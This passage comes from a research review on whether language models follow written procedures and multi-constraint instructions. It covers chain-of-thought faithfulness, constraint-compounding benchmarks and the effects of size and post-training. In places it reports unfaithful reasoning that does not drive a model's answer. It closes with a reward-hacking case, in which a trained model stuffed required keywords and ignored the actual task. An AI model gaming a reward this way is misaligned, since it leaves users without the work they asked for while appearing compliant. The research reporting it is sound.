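*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an influential earlier study, found the opposite effect of size. The researchers tested models from Anthropic on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They first cut short a 175-billion-parameter model's chains of thought, or inserted mistakes into them, to see whether its answers changed. The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% on three sets of school science questions.

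To compare model sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a measure that took less computation: how often a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. On seven of the eight benchmarks, the two answers matched more often for the 175-billion-parameter model than for the 13-billion-parameter model. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that the larger model relied less on its reasoning steps. On addition problems, the answers also matched more often as models grew and as the sums got easier.

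This measure can't show how a model would answer if one of its written steps were edited. On the easiest science questions, the 175-billion-parameter model was right 96% of the time both with and without a chain of thought. Two right answers to the same question always match, so its answers with and without the chain had to match on at least 92% of the questions, whatever role the written steps played.

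Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the size comparison on three families of open models and found similar trends in some of them. They also found a flaw in the measure that affects weak models. A model that ignores the question and always picks option A gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought, so it can be mistaken for one that ignores its reasoning. To correct this, they divided the measure by how often a model picks the same letter after the options are reordered.

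After the correction, accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the measure, and more accurate models seemed to rely less on their steps. Bentham and colleagues conclude that the measure may largely reflect accuracy. In the box-swap study, by contrast, more accurate models seemed to rely more on their steps, though Xin presents the 0.99 correlation as confirmation of Bentham's finding. The two measures are tied to accuracy for different reasons, since accurate models give matching answers in Bentham's test and carry an edit through correctly in the box-swap test.

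Human judgements have a similar problem. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) examined chains of thought that human annotators had marked as unfaithful, meaning that the stated reasoning did not produce the answer. The answer was also wrong in 69% of these cases.

The studies by Lanham and by Xin are compatible because they used different kinds of task. Many school science questions depend on a fact that a large model already knows, so writing out steps adds little. In the box-swap task, no model with up to 14 billion parameters could manage four or more swaps without writing them out. Capable models that had to answer directly were right 4.1% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed among the 24 possible arrangements. With only two swaps, direct accuracy rose with size, from 9% to 58% in the post-trained Qwen3 models. Xin expects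 larger models to eventually rely less on short chains.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports a similar pattern in newer models, based on their internal activity rather than a comparison of answers. Researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from this activity while the model was still reasoning. On a general-knowledge benchmark, the probes predicted the answer at the start of the reasoning more accurately in larger models of the DeepSeek-R1 family than in smaller ones. The larger models still wrote out steps towards an answer that was already largely predictable.

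Other studies test whether a model's written steps mention that a hint in the prompt influenced its answer. This is a different property, since an answer can depend on the written steps even if they omit the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) finds almost no relationship between model size and acknowledging the hint across 12 open reasoning models. Active parameter count explains only 7% of the variation, and two 32-billion-parameter models scored 56% and 81%.

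A large model may be able to follow a short protocol such as the refund check without writing anything down, in which case a tidy set of written steps is weak evidence that it used them. The shop could try Xin's test on the lamp case by changing the written count from 30 days to 31 and seeing whether the model now refuses the refund. But the two dates are still in the prompt, so the model might recount the days and correct the error. It would then grant the refund, just as it would if it had ignored the written count. Correcting an error is harder in Xin's puzzle, because the model would have to redo every earlier swap.

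### What a model can compute in one pass

How much a model can do without writing out its steps depends partly on its depth. The models in these experiments are transformers, which are built as a stack of layers. To produce a token, the model passes information through the stack once. Each layer processes the whole text in parallel, and only later layers can build on its results. The fixed number of layers therefore limits how many operations can follow one another in a single pass, however long the procedure in the prompt is.

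Writing a step gets around this limit because the next pass can start from the intermediate result at the first layer. A model with 40 layers that writes 100 tokens can perform up to 4,000 layers of computation in sequence instead of 40. As Xin notes, theoretical work has shown that this extends what a transformer of fixed depth can compute. Rows of dots did not carry a result from one pass to the next, which fits the early finding, confirmed by Lanham and colleagues, that they are no substitute for written steps.

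Developers can add parameters by adding layers (depth) or by making each layer larger (width). A wider layer can store more knowledge and do more work in parallel, but only extra depth allows more operations in sequence. The Qwen3 models that Xin tested grew mostly in width. From the smallest to the largest, the parameter count excluding the vocabulary rises 30-fold, but the number of layers rises only from 28 to 40, while the width rises from 1,024 numbers per token to 5,120. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how many dependent steps a model could take without writing them down.

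Complexity theory sets a stricter limit, but it does not apply to Xin's four boxes. Under common assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve if their components can count inputs. Barrington's theorem implies that tracking five items through a list of swaps is among the hardest problems in another class, NC¹. If the two classes differ, as most complexity theorists believe, no transformer of fixed depth can track five items through lists of every length in one pass, even if its width grows at any reasonable rate with the length of the list.

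Four items are easier because their permutations form what mathematicians call a solvable group. This means that the task breaks down into stages in which the order of the operations no longer matters, so a network can count instead of working through the swaps one by one:

1. Count whether the number of swaps is odd or even.
2. Use a count that starts again after every three to find how the swaps have rearranged the three ways of dividing four boxes into two pairs.
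3. Use two more odd-or-even counts to fix the exact arrangement.

These counts have 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible outcomes, one for each arrangement of the letters. A network of fixed depth can do each count over the whole list at once, so it could in principle handle a list of any length. The permutations of five items can't be broken down this way. Xin's early trials used five boxes, without number labels, but the small models got almost every step wrong, and Xin switched to four.

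The theoretical limit would not explain the failures even with five boxes, because it concerns lists of unlimited length. A network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. For 24 swaps this takes five rounds, which should fit within 40 layers. The models' failure on four swaps without written steps therefore reflects their training, and a larger or differently trained model might succeed. If such a model could complete a protocol in one pass, correct written steps would no longer be good evidence that it had used them to reach its answer.

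## Many requirements at once

A protocol usually prescribes the form of the output as well as the steps. Each step of the refund check, such as counting the days, happens once, but the requirement to answer in exactly four lines applies to the whole answer, so an extra line anywhere violates it. A shop might add that the answer must be in the customer's language, stay under 60 words, quote the order number and promise no payment date. Each of these is a constraint, meaning one checkable requirement on the output, and the answer must meet all of them at once. Constraints can also compete, since every detail the model quotes uses up part of the word limit.

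### Two scores for the same output

Suppose a response must meet ten constraints, the model meets each of them 96% of the time, and its failures are independent. The model scores 96% if each constraint is graded separately, but only about 66% (0.96¹⁰) if a response counts only when it meets all ten. The arithmetic is the same as for ten steps in a row, but even a 60-word answer may have to meet ten constraints.

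The 66% figure depends on misses being independent across constraints. The share of responses meeting all ten would be 60% if no response missed more than one constraint, and 96% if the misses always fell in the same responses.

Two experiments suggest that treating failures on different constraints as independent is a reasonable approximation. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models writing tasks with between 1 and 12 constraints and checked every response with software. For a given model and number of constraints, missing one constraint barely predicted missing another (average correlation 0.067). The main exceptions were pairs that depended on the same feature, such as the number of sentences. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, found that models met all their constraints slightly more often than they would if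 failures were independent, by 3 percentage points with two constraints and 6 with three. They attribute this to some tasks making every constraint harder to meet.

The two scores can differ widely for the same model. Across all of Vasileva's solvable tasks, GPT-5.5 met 79.8% of the constraints and produced a fully compliant response 64.2% of the time. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters met 46.4% of the constraints but fully complied only 12.4% of the time. GPT-5.5's all-or-nothing score fell below 50% at seven constraints, and 12 of the 15 models fell below 50% at three or fewer.

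Many of these constraints were harder than any a shop would set. Given only one constraint, models included required words 98% of the time but correctly stated the length of their own text only 22% of the time. Some failures came from a limit on output length. Raising the limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens moved Claude 4.7 Opus from tenth place to second.

### Five hundred keywords

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) tested many more constraints at once. In their benchmark, IFScale, a model must write a business report that includes between 10 and 500 exact keywords drawn from American companies' annual filings. Each of 20 models wrote five reports at each of 50 list lengths, and software counted the keywords.

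Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score with 500 keywords, 68.9%. The score is the share of required keywords included, so its average report lacked more than 150 of them. With 250 keywords, OpenAI's o3 included 97.8% when set to reason at high effort, which still means it missed five or six per report on average. If those misses were independent, fewer than one report in 200 would include every keyword.

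Scores declined in three ways as the lists grew:

- **Threshold:** Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 stayed nearly perfect up to 150 keywords or more, then declined faster and less predictably.
- **Linear:** GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost accuracy at a roughly steady rate.
- **Exponential:** Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout dropped quickly and then levelled off at between 7% and 15%.

These patterns look the same in a short test. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout both included every keyword when there were ten, but with 50 keywords, Gemini scored 99.6% and Llama scored 54.4%.

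Larger models generally did better. At 500 keywords, GPT-4.1 scored 48.9%, GPT-4.1 mini 27.2% and GPT-4.1 nano 16.2%. OpenAI has not published their sizes, though the names suggest the order. But GPT-4o scored 15.4%, slightly below nano, and Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters scored 20.9%, below GPT-4.1 mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat the newer Claude Opus 4, and Grok 3 without its reasoning mode came within a point of o3. More reasoning also helped o3, which scored 51.6% at medium effort and 62.8% at high effort.

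The number of keywords is an imperfect measure of how much a model can keep track of. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) points out that adding constraints to a single text also makes the text harder to write, because each new keyword has to fit with all the others. At 500 keywords, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to be a keyword, and its reports became less coherent. A model can therefore meet more constraints while doing the main task worse.

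The order of the list also mattered. Jaroslawicz and colleagues found that most models missed later keywords more often than earlier ones, especially in lists of 150 to 200. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), which tested up to 20 constraints of more varied kinds, reports that Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models complied more often with constraints near the start, but Claude and Gemini models with those near the end. A shop that puts its most important requirement first may therefore need to move it when it changes models. The same paper reports that compliance dropped distinctly in nearly all models above 15 constraints.

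### Constraints on a section and on a whole document

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) compared constraints that apply to one part of an output with constraints that apply to all of it. It had 17 models draft documents on topics from Wikipedia. In the section tasks, the model received an outline, and each constraint applied to one section. For example, one section of a document about ice hockey had to be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. The whole-document tasks had no outline, and every constraint applied to the full text.

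The scores are weighted averages over constraints, so a response can score well without meeting all of them:

| Model | Total parameters | Section tasks | Whole-document tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Not published | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 nano | Not published | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 0.94 | 0.81 |
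| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| gpt-oss-20b | About 20 billion | 0.76 | 0.67 |

GPT-5.5 led on the section tasks. But as the ten-constraint example shows, about a third of responses can miss at least one constraint even when the average is 0.96, and these documents had up to 80 constraints.

GPT-5.5's 37-point lead over GPT-5 nano disappeared on the whole-document tasks, where the two models tied. GPT-5 nano also scored higher than Claude Fable 5, which got 0.65. GPT-5 nano is presumably much smaller than GPT-5.5, but without parameter counts we can't tell from the tie how much size contributes. The tie does show that a large lead on one kind of constraint may not carry over to another.

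GPT-5 nano scored higher on whole documents than on sections, but the whole-document tasks had far fewer constraints, and nano's score on the section tasks fell from about 0.7 to 0.47 as the number of constraints grew. Its higher score therefore doesn't show that whole-document constraints were easier for it. When Goldstein and colleagues compared only tasks with ten constraints or fewer, every model in the comparison except Qwen3.8 did significantly worse on whole documents.

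The open models give better evidence about size. The three with more than a trillion parameters beat the two small ones on both kinds of task, though by only a few points in some cases. Within each group, however, DeepSeek V4 Pro beat the larger Qwen3.8, and gpt-oss-20b beat the larger Qwen3-32B. These models come from different developers, so differences in training could explain either result. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model and differ only in post-training. Both scored 0.86 on section tasks, but on whole documents GLM-5.2 scored 0.78 and GLM-5.3 scored 0.60, so post-training must explain that gap.

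Size seems to have helped most in keeping constraints on different sections from interfering with one another. Goldstein and colleagues held the number of constraints on one section fixed while increasing the number elsewhere in the document across four levels. Each increase lowered the section's score by 4.7% for Qwen3-32B and 3.8% for gpt-oss-20b, but by only 0.4% to 1.1% for the three largest open models.

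Software checked constraints such as language, capital letters and word counts. Another model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, judged whether the text covered the required content and whether its tables, lists and code were suitable. Compared with human verdicts on 305 examples, the model wrongly rejected 6 of 227 valid outputs and wrongly accepted 45 of 78 invalid ones. Its F1 score, which combines how often its verdicts are right with how many of the relevant cases it finds, was 0.73 out of a possible 1.

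The scores are therefore probably too high, and a gap of a few points between two models means little. But the judge's leniency is unlikely to explain why scores fell on whole documents. When given full responses instead of the relevant passages, the judge accepted 68 of the 78 invalid outputs, so it was probably even more lenient on whole-document tasks.

A different limitation could explain part of the fall. The software that generated the tasks did not check all of a task's constraints against one another, so some tasks may contain constraints that no model, however large, could meet together.

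### Comparisons within model families

Xu and colleagues' benchmark spreads constraints over a conversation and scores only the final reply, which must meet all of them. They avoided most impossible tasks by keeping only those that a strong model had completed at least once in eight attempts. In one half of the benchmark, each task has one to three constraints from IFBench, an existing benchmark of requirements that software can check, such as putting a keyword at an exact position. The other half follows AdvancedIF, which uses expert-written checklists covering matters such as tone and audience. Tasks in this half have an average of 6.8 checklist items, and the score averages the verdicts of three judge models.

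They also ran seven open models on IFBench itself. All the scores in this table are all-or-nothing, and the models answered with their reasoning mode off:

| Model | Parameters | IFBench | ComplexIF, software-checked | ComplexIF, checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 billion | 28.3% | 14.8% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9 billion | 34.7% | 15.8% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 27 billion | 44.0% | 22.2% | 63.7% |
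| Gemma 4 | 12 billion | 37.0% | 23.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 51.0% | 27.5% | 65.3% |

Scores rose with size in both families on all three tests. The Qwen3.5 models are especially useful for studying the effect of size because they differ mainly in that respect. An almost sevenfold increase in size raised their scores on the software-checked tasks by about 7 points. Turning on reasoning added 12 points to the score of the 9-billion-parameter model and 15 to that of the 27-billion-parameter one. As on Inverse IFEval, the smaller model with reasoning (28.0%) beat the larger one without it (22.3%).

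Even the best models were far from reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro led the software-checked tasks with 48.4%, and Claude Opus 4.6 led the checklist tasks with 76.5%. On the checklists, the 14 models met 90.6% of individual items on average. If misses were independent, about 51% of replies would meet every item on a checklist averaging 6.8 items. The models averaged roughly 65%, so misses tended to occur in the same replies. Conversation length made no detectable difference between four and ten user turns, which suggests that the models had trouble meeting the constraints together rather than remembering them.

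In an earlier paper, *MulDimIF*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) also found that larger models usually did better. They gave 18 models 1,200 prompts at four levels of difficulty. First-level prompts had one or two constraints of a single type, such as length or format, while fourth-level prompts had four to eight constraints of four types. Average accuracy fell from 80.8% at the first level to 36.8% at the fourth. If a model met each of four independent requirements 80.8% of the time, it would meet all four about 43% of the time, so compounding accounts for most of the drop.

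Llama 3.1 improved from 36.2% with 8 billion parameters to 56.8% with 70 billion, and from 12.0% to 36.7% at the hardest level. The clearest exception was Qwen3 without reasoning, where the 14-billion-parameter model scored 60.0% and the 32-billion one 58.9%. That 13-prompt gap is well within chance, and the two models had different post-training. With reasoning on, the larger model led by about 2 points. Most models did best when the prompt included worked examples and worst when it put the constraints in ordinary sentences, as many workplace procedures do.

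Guo, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *StyleBench*, studied instructions closer to a reasoning protocol. They asked 15 open models, with 270 million to 120 billion parameters, to solve problems in five prescribed styles, such as exploring several branches and taking a vote. They conclude that larger models are better at following instructions about how to reason and how to format the answer. Small models often left out the box meant for the final answer, even when they partly understood the problem. They base this conclusion on example responses, because the experiment measured the accuracy of answers, not adherence to the instructions.

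In Vasileva's tests, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters met 44.6% of constraints and produced a fully compliant response 11.6% of the time. The 405-billion-parameter version, nearly six times as large, improved these figures by only 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points. Vasileva concludes that scale does not predict performance on combined constraints, but bases this on a comparison of Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose sizes Google has not published. Which Gemini model did better also depends on the score used, since Flash-Lite met more individual constraints (56.6% against 42.1%) but Pro met every constraint more often (39.4% against 24.1%). The Llama comparison is better evidence that extra parameters may add little, though it covers only two models from an older family.

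### Which readings of "guarantee" are affected

These results are most relevant to the threshold reading, that models above some size comply at a stated rate. No model in these tests, including the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, came close to 99.9% on long lists of constraints. A threshold might already exist for short lists of easy requirements. Many models in IFScale included all ten keywords in all five reports, but that is only 50 keywords per model. By the rule of three, a perfect score on 50 keywords is compatible with a miss rate of up to 6%, even if every keyword counts as an independent trial.

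The results are consistent with the claim that greater size never makes a model worse at meeting many requirements at once. Where larger models scored lower than smaller ones, the gap could have been due to chance, the sizes were unpublished, or the models were trained differently. In the most closely matched comparison, among the Qwen3.5 models, all three scores rose with every increase in size.

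The slow improvement between the two Llama models is a problem for the vanishing-failure reading. The share of missed constraints fell from 55.4% to 53.6%. If each further sixfold increase in size cut that share by the same proportion, halving it would take about 21 such increases. The Qwen3.5 and smaller Llama models improved faster, so this rate is not a forecast for other families. The impossibility reading fails for every model that missed a constraint it could have met.

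## What training changes when size stays the same

The argument for larger models assumes that post-training preserves what a model gained from size. One way to test this is to change the training while keeping the number of parameters fixed, then measure how reliably the model follows written procedures. In several experiments, changing the training affected adherence more than a several-fold increase in size usually would. Adherence rose or fell depending on what the training rewarded.

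### What each kind of training rewards

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on sample responses, making each of their tokens more likely. The model learns the form of the samples along with their content. If the samples are long worked solutions to maths problems, it learns to write such solutions, even when users ask for something else.

Preference training uses comparisons between responses. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used human rankings to train a reward model. A later method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. In both cases, the model learns to follow a procedure only if whoever compared the responses noticed departures from it.

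Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program as the judge. For a maths problem, the program compares the final answer with the known one. The three outputs from the refund check show what a simple reward of this kind can miss:

| Output | Followed the protocol | Reward for the right decision | Reward for four headed lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| B | No | 1 | 1 |
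| C | Yes | 0 | 1 |

Neither reward distinguishes A from B, which never reported the final-sale mark. The program would have to check the content of the third line to tell them apart.

Rewarding right answers can make a model less likely to use the required form. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, regardless of form. If 8 of 16 responses use the required form and 6 of those are right, while 7 of the other 8 are right, the average reward is 13/16, or about 0.81, but responses in the required form average only 0.75. Training would then tend to make that form less common.

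### Maths problems with a required form

In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning models keep to a required form while solving maths problems. Their benchmark, MathIF, has 420 prompts, with problems ranging from primary school to international competition level. Software checks whether each response meets the prompt's one to three constraints, such as a word limit, a required language, a ban on commas or an exact closing phrase.

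None of the 23 models met every constraint on much more than half of the prompts. These are the results for the Qwen3 family:

| Parameters | Met every constraint | Right answers without constraints | Right answers with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 27.9% | 41.0% | 32.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 30.2% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| 4 billion | 44.1% | 68.1% | 58.6% |
| 8 billion | 37.9% | 69.5% | 66.4% |
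| 14 billion | 50.7% | 71.4% | 64.3% |
| 32 billion | 43.8% | 72.6% | 70.0% |

Adherence fell twice as size rose, but chance could explain much of this. With 420 prompts, a score near 44% has a standard error of √(0.44 × 0.56 / 420), or about 2.4 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so it must reach about 6.7 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. The fall from 4 to 8 billion parameters is 6.2 points, just under that threshold. The fall from 14 to 32 billion is 6.9 points, just over it, but one borderline result among five steps is weak evidence. The 14 and 32 billion parameter models also had different post-training. Because every model answered the same prompts, a prompt-by-prompt comparison might give a clearer answer.

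The rise from 27.9% to 50.7% between the smallest model and the 14-billion-parameter one is far too large to be due to chance. Size also helped the models answer correctly while following constraints. Adding constraints lowered answer accuracy by about 9 points in the smallest model and by less than 3 in the largest.

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 41.4%, which is 2.6 points below the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A gap that small could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that the smaller model was better. But even allowing for sampling error, the larger model is unlikely to be more than about 4 points better, although it has more than 17 times as many parameters.

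Some reversals between families are much better supported. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B met every constraint on only 15.5% of the prompts, 12 points below the smallest Qwen3 model, which is about one fiftieth the size. The six models with 32 billion parameters ranged from 15.5% to 43.8%. A size threshold for reliable adherence would therefore depend on how the model was trained.

Combining constraints explains only part of the failure rate. With a single constraint, the best model, Qwen3-14B, complied only 63.6% of the time. Compliance was also lower on harder maths problems. Qwen3-32B met every constraint on 73.3% of the primary-school problems but on 18.3% of the 60 hardest competition problems. Fu and colleagues capped responses at 16,384 tokens, so some responses to hard problems may have failed because they were cut off.

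### What reasoning training can cost

Fu and colleagues also compared three reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from. The parameter count is the same within each pair, so these results show the effect of training more directly. The scores are the share of IFEval prompts on which a model met every constraint:

| Model before and after reasoning training | Parameters | Before | After |
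|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 70 billion | 90.4% | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5, trained into s1 | 32 billion | 81.0% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, trained into OlympicCoder | 32 billion | 80.0% | 57.1% |

IFEval has 541 prompts, so all three drops are much larger than chance would produce. After reasoning training, the 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did before that training. These results are strong evidence against the premise that post-training preserves the gains from size. All three models learned by imitating worked solutions, so a reward for right answers did not cause the drops. A more likely explanation is that few of those solutions had to follow a user's instructions about form.

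To compare training methods, Fu and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5 models on about 18,000 worked solutions, on a reward for right answers, or on one after the other. The 7-billion-parameter general model changed the most:

| Training | Met every constraint | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Worked solutions | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Worked solutions, then reward for right answers | 7.6% | 32.8% |
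| Reward for right answers only | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| Reward for right answers, plus a small reward for format | 14.5% | 24.8% |

The format reward was 0.1 for using the special markers that separate the reasoning from the answer. It did not depend on whether the model followed any of the user's constraints, but adherence stayed near its original level.

In the other three models, adherence also fell under each of the first three training methods, but only by about 2 points or less, which chance could explain. All four were base models without instruction tuning, and their adherence was already low, so it had little room to fall. The experiment therefore shows a clear drop in only one model, though the direction was the same in all four.

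### Longer reasoning and repeated instructions

Fu and colleagues suspected that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. In three models, responses with longer chains of thought met fewer constraints. This pattern alone does little to confirm their suspicion, because hard problems lead to longer reasoning and may also make models miss constraints for other reasons.

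They then lengthened the reasoning artificially. Each time a 1.5-billion-parameter model was about to stop reasoning, software added the word "Wait", which made it continue. As the extensions rose from two to eight, the model met a steadily smaller share of the constraints on primary-school problems. The problems were the same throughout, so their difficulty can't explain the decline, though the result comes from a single small model.

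The same model also went through reinforcement learning with different limits on response length. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, it met every constraint on 19.0% of prompts and solved 28.7% of a separate set of maths problems. With a limit of about 8,000, it met every constraint on 14.3% of prompts and solved 39.8% of the maths problems. The gain in maths is large, but the fall in adherence is barely small enough to be explained by chance.

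Repeating the constraints at the end of the reasoning had a bigger effect. It raised the share of prompts on which Qwen3-32B met every constraint from 43.8% to 59.3%, well above the score of any model in the main test. The model could therefore meet many of the constraints it had missed. But its share of correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The tradeoff was much worse for Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, whose answer accuracy dropped from 51.9% to 30.0% while its share of constraints met rose by less than one percentage point.

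### Asking a model to think first

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, changed only the prompt, asking models to reason step by step before answering. They measured the share of constraints met on IFEval and ComplexBench. On ComplexBench, some constraints depend on others, and a model that fails one also fails those that depend on it. Reasoning first lowered the scores of 13 of 14 models on IFEval and all 14 on ComplexBench.

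The Llama models scored lower on IFEval when they reasoned before answering, and greater size did not prevent the loss. The 1-, 3- and 70-billion-parameter models each lost between 8 and 9 points, and the 8-billion-parameter model lost 16. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 77.3% when it reasoned first, barely more than the 75.2% that the 8-billion-parameter model scored when it answered directly.

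Models trained to reason by their own developers lost much less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% on IFEval without its reasoning mode and 90.2% with it. DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.2%, and its reasoning version, R1, scored 83.3%. On ComplexBench, the scores in each pair differed by less than one point. Anthropic and DeepSeek trained these models for general use as well as for reasoning, which may explain why the models didn't show the large losses that Fu and colleagues found in models trained on worked solutions.

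Li and colleagues read more than 1,500 cases to see what effect reasoning had. Reasoning often helped with structure, such as valid JSON, and with unusual word requirements, such as using exactly 15 capitalised words. It often hurt when the model planned the content and neglected a simple limit, or when it added a helpful extra, such as an English explanation in an answer that had to be entirely in another language.

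They also examined attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens as it writes a new one. When models reasoned first, they usually gave less weight to the words stating the constraints while writing the answer. In a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, this drop was larger on average in cases where reasoning had made adherence worse. This correlation fits the idea that reasoning draws a model away from its instructions, but doesn't prove it.

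Unlike Fu and colleagues, Li and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between reasoning length and adherence. Problem difficulty in MathIF may explain part of the disagreement, because it varies widely and affects both length and adherence.

A separate classifier, trained for each model to decide when to reason, was the most consistent of four remedies. It recovered much of the loss, but most models still did slightly worse on IFEval than when they always answered directly. Asking a model to review its own answer worked better for strong models. It raised DeepSeek-V3 to 88.3% on IFEval, above its score without reasoning, but made the smallest Llama model worse. Larger models therefore seem better able to correct their failures, even where size doesn't prevent those failures.

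### Rules that require judgement

Other tests favour reasoning, including *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which studied systems that search a company's documents and put the results in the prompt. Its 983 Chinese-language cases come from real company queries and average 8.4 constraints per query. In some cases the documents are mostly irrelevant, lack the answer or contradict one another. The constraints may include rules for these situations, such as reporting that information is missing or citing both sides of a conflict. Such rules resemble branches in a reasoning protocol, because the model must first recognise which situation it is in.

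Two comparisons pair a reasoning model with a standard model of the same size. When the documents lacked the answer, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B correctly declined to answer 18.1 percentage points more often than the standard version. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model in the other pair, recognised contradictions in 44.3% of cases, against 29.8% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The DeepSeek models are less closely matched because V3.1 was released after the version of R1 tested.

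Reasoning improved complete adherence less. When many of the documents were irrelevant, it raised the share of Qwen3-235B's responses that met every constraint from 20.8% to 26.8%. On the same measure, DeepSeek-R1 scored 21.9% and V3.1 scored 22.1%. No model reliably recognised when information was missing. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, correctly declining in 42.7% of those cases.

Size also helped. Among Qwen3 reasoning models, the share of responses meeting every constraint rose from 12.3% at 8 billion parameters to 15.9% at 32 billion and 26.8% at 235 billion. Miao and colleagues say this ability emerges only at substantial scale. However, the largest model came from a later release with different post-training, so the last increase may not be due to size alone. A fairer comparison is between two standard models from that later release, which scored 13.2% at 30 billion parameters and 20.8%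 at 235 billion. That 7.6-point gain is close to the 6 points that reasoning added at a fixed size.

All 13 models recognised contradictions more often when the prompt included explicit rules for handling the documents. The rules had less effect on whether models declined to answer when information was missing, where only two improved by a statistically significant margin. A contradiction is visible in the text, whereas noticing missing information requires judging whether the evidence is enough. Miao and colleagues used different cases for prompts with and without the rules, so differences between the cases may also have contributed to these results.

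The conflicting results make more sense when separated by kind of rule. Reasoning tends to help when the model has to work out what a rule requires, and to hurt when the rule is simple but easy to forget. One exception is *ComplexIF*, where Qwen3.5 models also met more software-checked constraints with their reasoning mode on. In the refund check, reasoning might help a model decide whether a complaint describes a defect but lead it to add a fifth line explaining the decision.

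### Rewarding constraints directly

If training on right answers neglects form, developers can reward form instead. Models of a fixed size have room to improve this way. *VerIF* (2025) gave two models 64 attempts at each IFEval prompt. The share of prompts with at least one fully compliant response was more than 20% higher than with a single attempt. Reinforcement learning can make compliant responses more common, as long as some attempts comply.

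Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, took ordinary requests and added up to six constraints to each. Software checked every constraint, and the reward was a weighted sum:

reward = v₁m₁w₁ + v₂m₂w₂ + … + vₙmₙwₙ

Here v is the result of checking each constraint, and m and w set how much that constraint counts, so a response earns partial credit for meeting some of its constraints. The sum doesn't measure whether the response does what the user asked.

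Training Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1, with GRPO raised its IFEval score from 81.1% to 92.2%. Its score on IFBench, which uses 58 kinds of constraint absent from the training, rose from 25.5% to 44.6%. The training carried over to new constraints, but the model still followed them far less reliably than those in IFEval.

Pyatkin and colleagues compared GRPO with DPO on the same prompts and from the same starting model. GRPO reached 89.7% on IFEval and DPO 79.7%, but their IFBench scores were within about a point of each other. One weakness of DPO was its need for examples of fully compliant responses, which existing models seldom produced for hard prompts. Only 2% of the fully compliant responses had met five constraints. Training with several constraints per prompt worked better than training with one, even though the test prompts contained at most three.

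In 2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Scores have since risen. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* ranks Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, which still leaves about one failure in six.

### Meeting the constraints and neglecting the task

As a side effect, the training by Pyatkin and colleagues lowered Tülu's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general response quality, from 33.5 to 21.3, though the model's maths score hardly changed. GPT-4.1 also rated the trained model's responses lower than the original's when it judged them on the request alone, without the constraints.

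In one prompt, the model had to work out how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The response also had to include at least 972 words, at least six highlighted passages and certain keywords, including "interview" five times. The trained model repeatedly wrote the keywords in bold and never addressed the flower shop. This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the reward's designers wanted.

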